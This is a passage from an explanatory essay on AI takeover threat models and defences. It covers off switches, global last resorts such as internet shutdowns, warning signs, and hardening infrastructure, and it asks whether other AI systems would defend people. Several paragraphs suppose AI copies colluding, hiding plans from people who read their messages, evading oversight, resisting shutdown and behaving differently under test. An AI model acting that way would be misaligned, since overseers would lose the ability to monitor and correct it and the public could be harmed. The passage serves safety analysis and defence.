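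Sienicki and Sienicki list three problems with relying on an off switch: a system may run in many places, people may depend on it, and they may not detect the danger in time. The first problem is easier to overcome when the operation is large. A headquarters running a million copies of the system would use about as much power as a big data centre, and workers could disconnect it at the substation. Dependence can make people reluctant to act even when they know which switch to use. If the same system scheduled a country's food deliveries, switching it off might empty the shops.

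*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI system that has already spread around the world. Governments could shut down the global internet, release a specialised AI to hunt the hostile one, or set off a nuclear weapon high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. All three have an uncertain chance of success and could do great harm to people. The internet shutdown and the pulse could also cut the communications people would need to organise their response.

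Such measures would also harm an AI system that still depended on human industry. People can survive without power for longer than most data centres can run on stored fuel, though some would die in hospitals and unheated homes. A long blackout might therefore defeat the AI, but it would do terrible harm. A government would accept that harm only if it was already convinced that the AI posed a worse danger, and the exercises suggest that it would struggle to become convinced quickly. A system with its own robots, solar panels and spare parts could outlast the blackout.

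### Whose side would other AI systems be on?

People could use other AI systems to defend themselves against a hostile one. In every run of RAND's American exercise, at least some players argued that defenders would need AI of their own. If 1% of Karnofsky's 300 million copies turned against people, those 3 million would face 297 million still working for people. The defenders would also have the legal owners, the police and the power companies on their side. The 3 million should lose unless attack is much easier than defence.

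Karnofsky answers in the same Cold Takes post that many AI systems create no balance of power if they all join the same side. They might, especially if the defending systems are copies of the attacking model, because whatever made one copy turn could make the others turn too. Defenders could use models from several developers, but companies train their models in similar ways, so the models might share some of the same faults.

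All the routes would still require coordination. The systems would have to find one another, agree on a plan and hide it from people who can read their messages. Copies of one model might need little discussion, since they would tend to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Models with different owners and instructions would need more, and any one of them could expose the rest by reporting the plan. Defenders could improve their odds by using some simple programs that only check for particular changes, because these programs couldn't understand a plot well enough to join it.

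Early failures should also give people some warning. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, AI would have to get much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before the worst scenarios became possible. The article cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that the systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control. That report came out before this autumn's models, which are better at working alone for long periods and breaking into networks. But systems still learning to do these things would presumably fail sometimes, and some failures would be visible.

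Karnofsky expects warnings but doubts that people could use them to stop a takeover early. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs but can start suddenly once people see a chance to coordinate and win. AI systems might similarly behave well until enough of them could act together. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in real use, which would make tests a less useful source of warnings.

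RAND's exercises support him on one point, since officials found it hard to interpret even a deadly attack. The comparison with revolutions works less well for physical power, because rebels already have bodies, and often weapons, before anyone sees them as rebels, while software would first have to acquire its physical means. People have many chances to notice a private army of robots, but not if governments or companies ordered the robots themselves, as in Greenblatt's robot coup.

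Making infrastructure harder to attack is one way to depend less on warnings. A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence. The post argues that this protection, if it worked, would also protect people from an obedient superintelligence used by a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Defenders wouldn't have to know who was attacking, and not knowing this had delayed RAND's players.

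Some of this protection is simple, such as circuit breakers with handles and separately wired brakes on robots. These devices make it more likely that people can undo an attack, even if they can't prevent it. But they help only while someone is there who knows how to use them and is free to do so. When a company automates a power station, it may remove the handles as well as the staff because both seem unnecessary.
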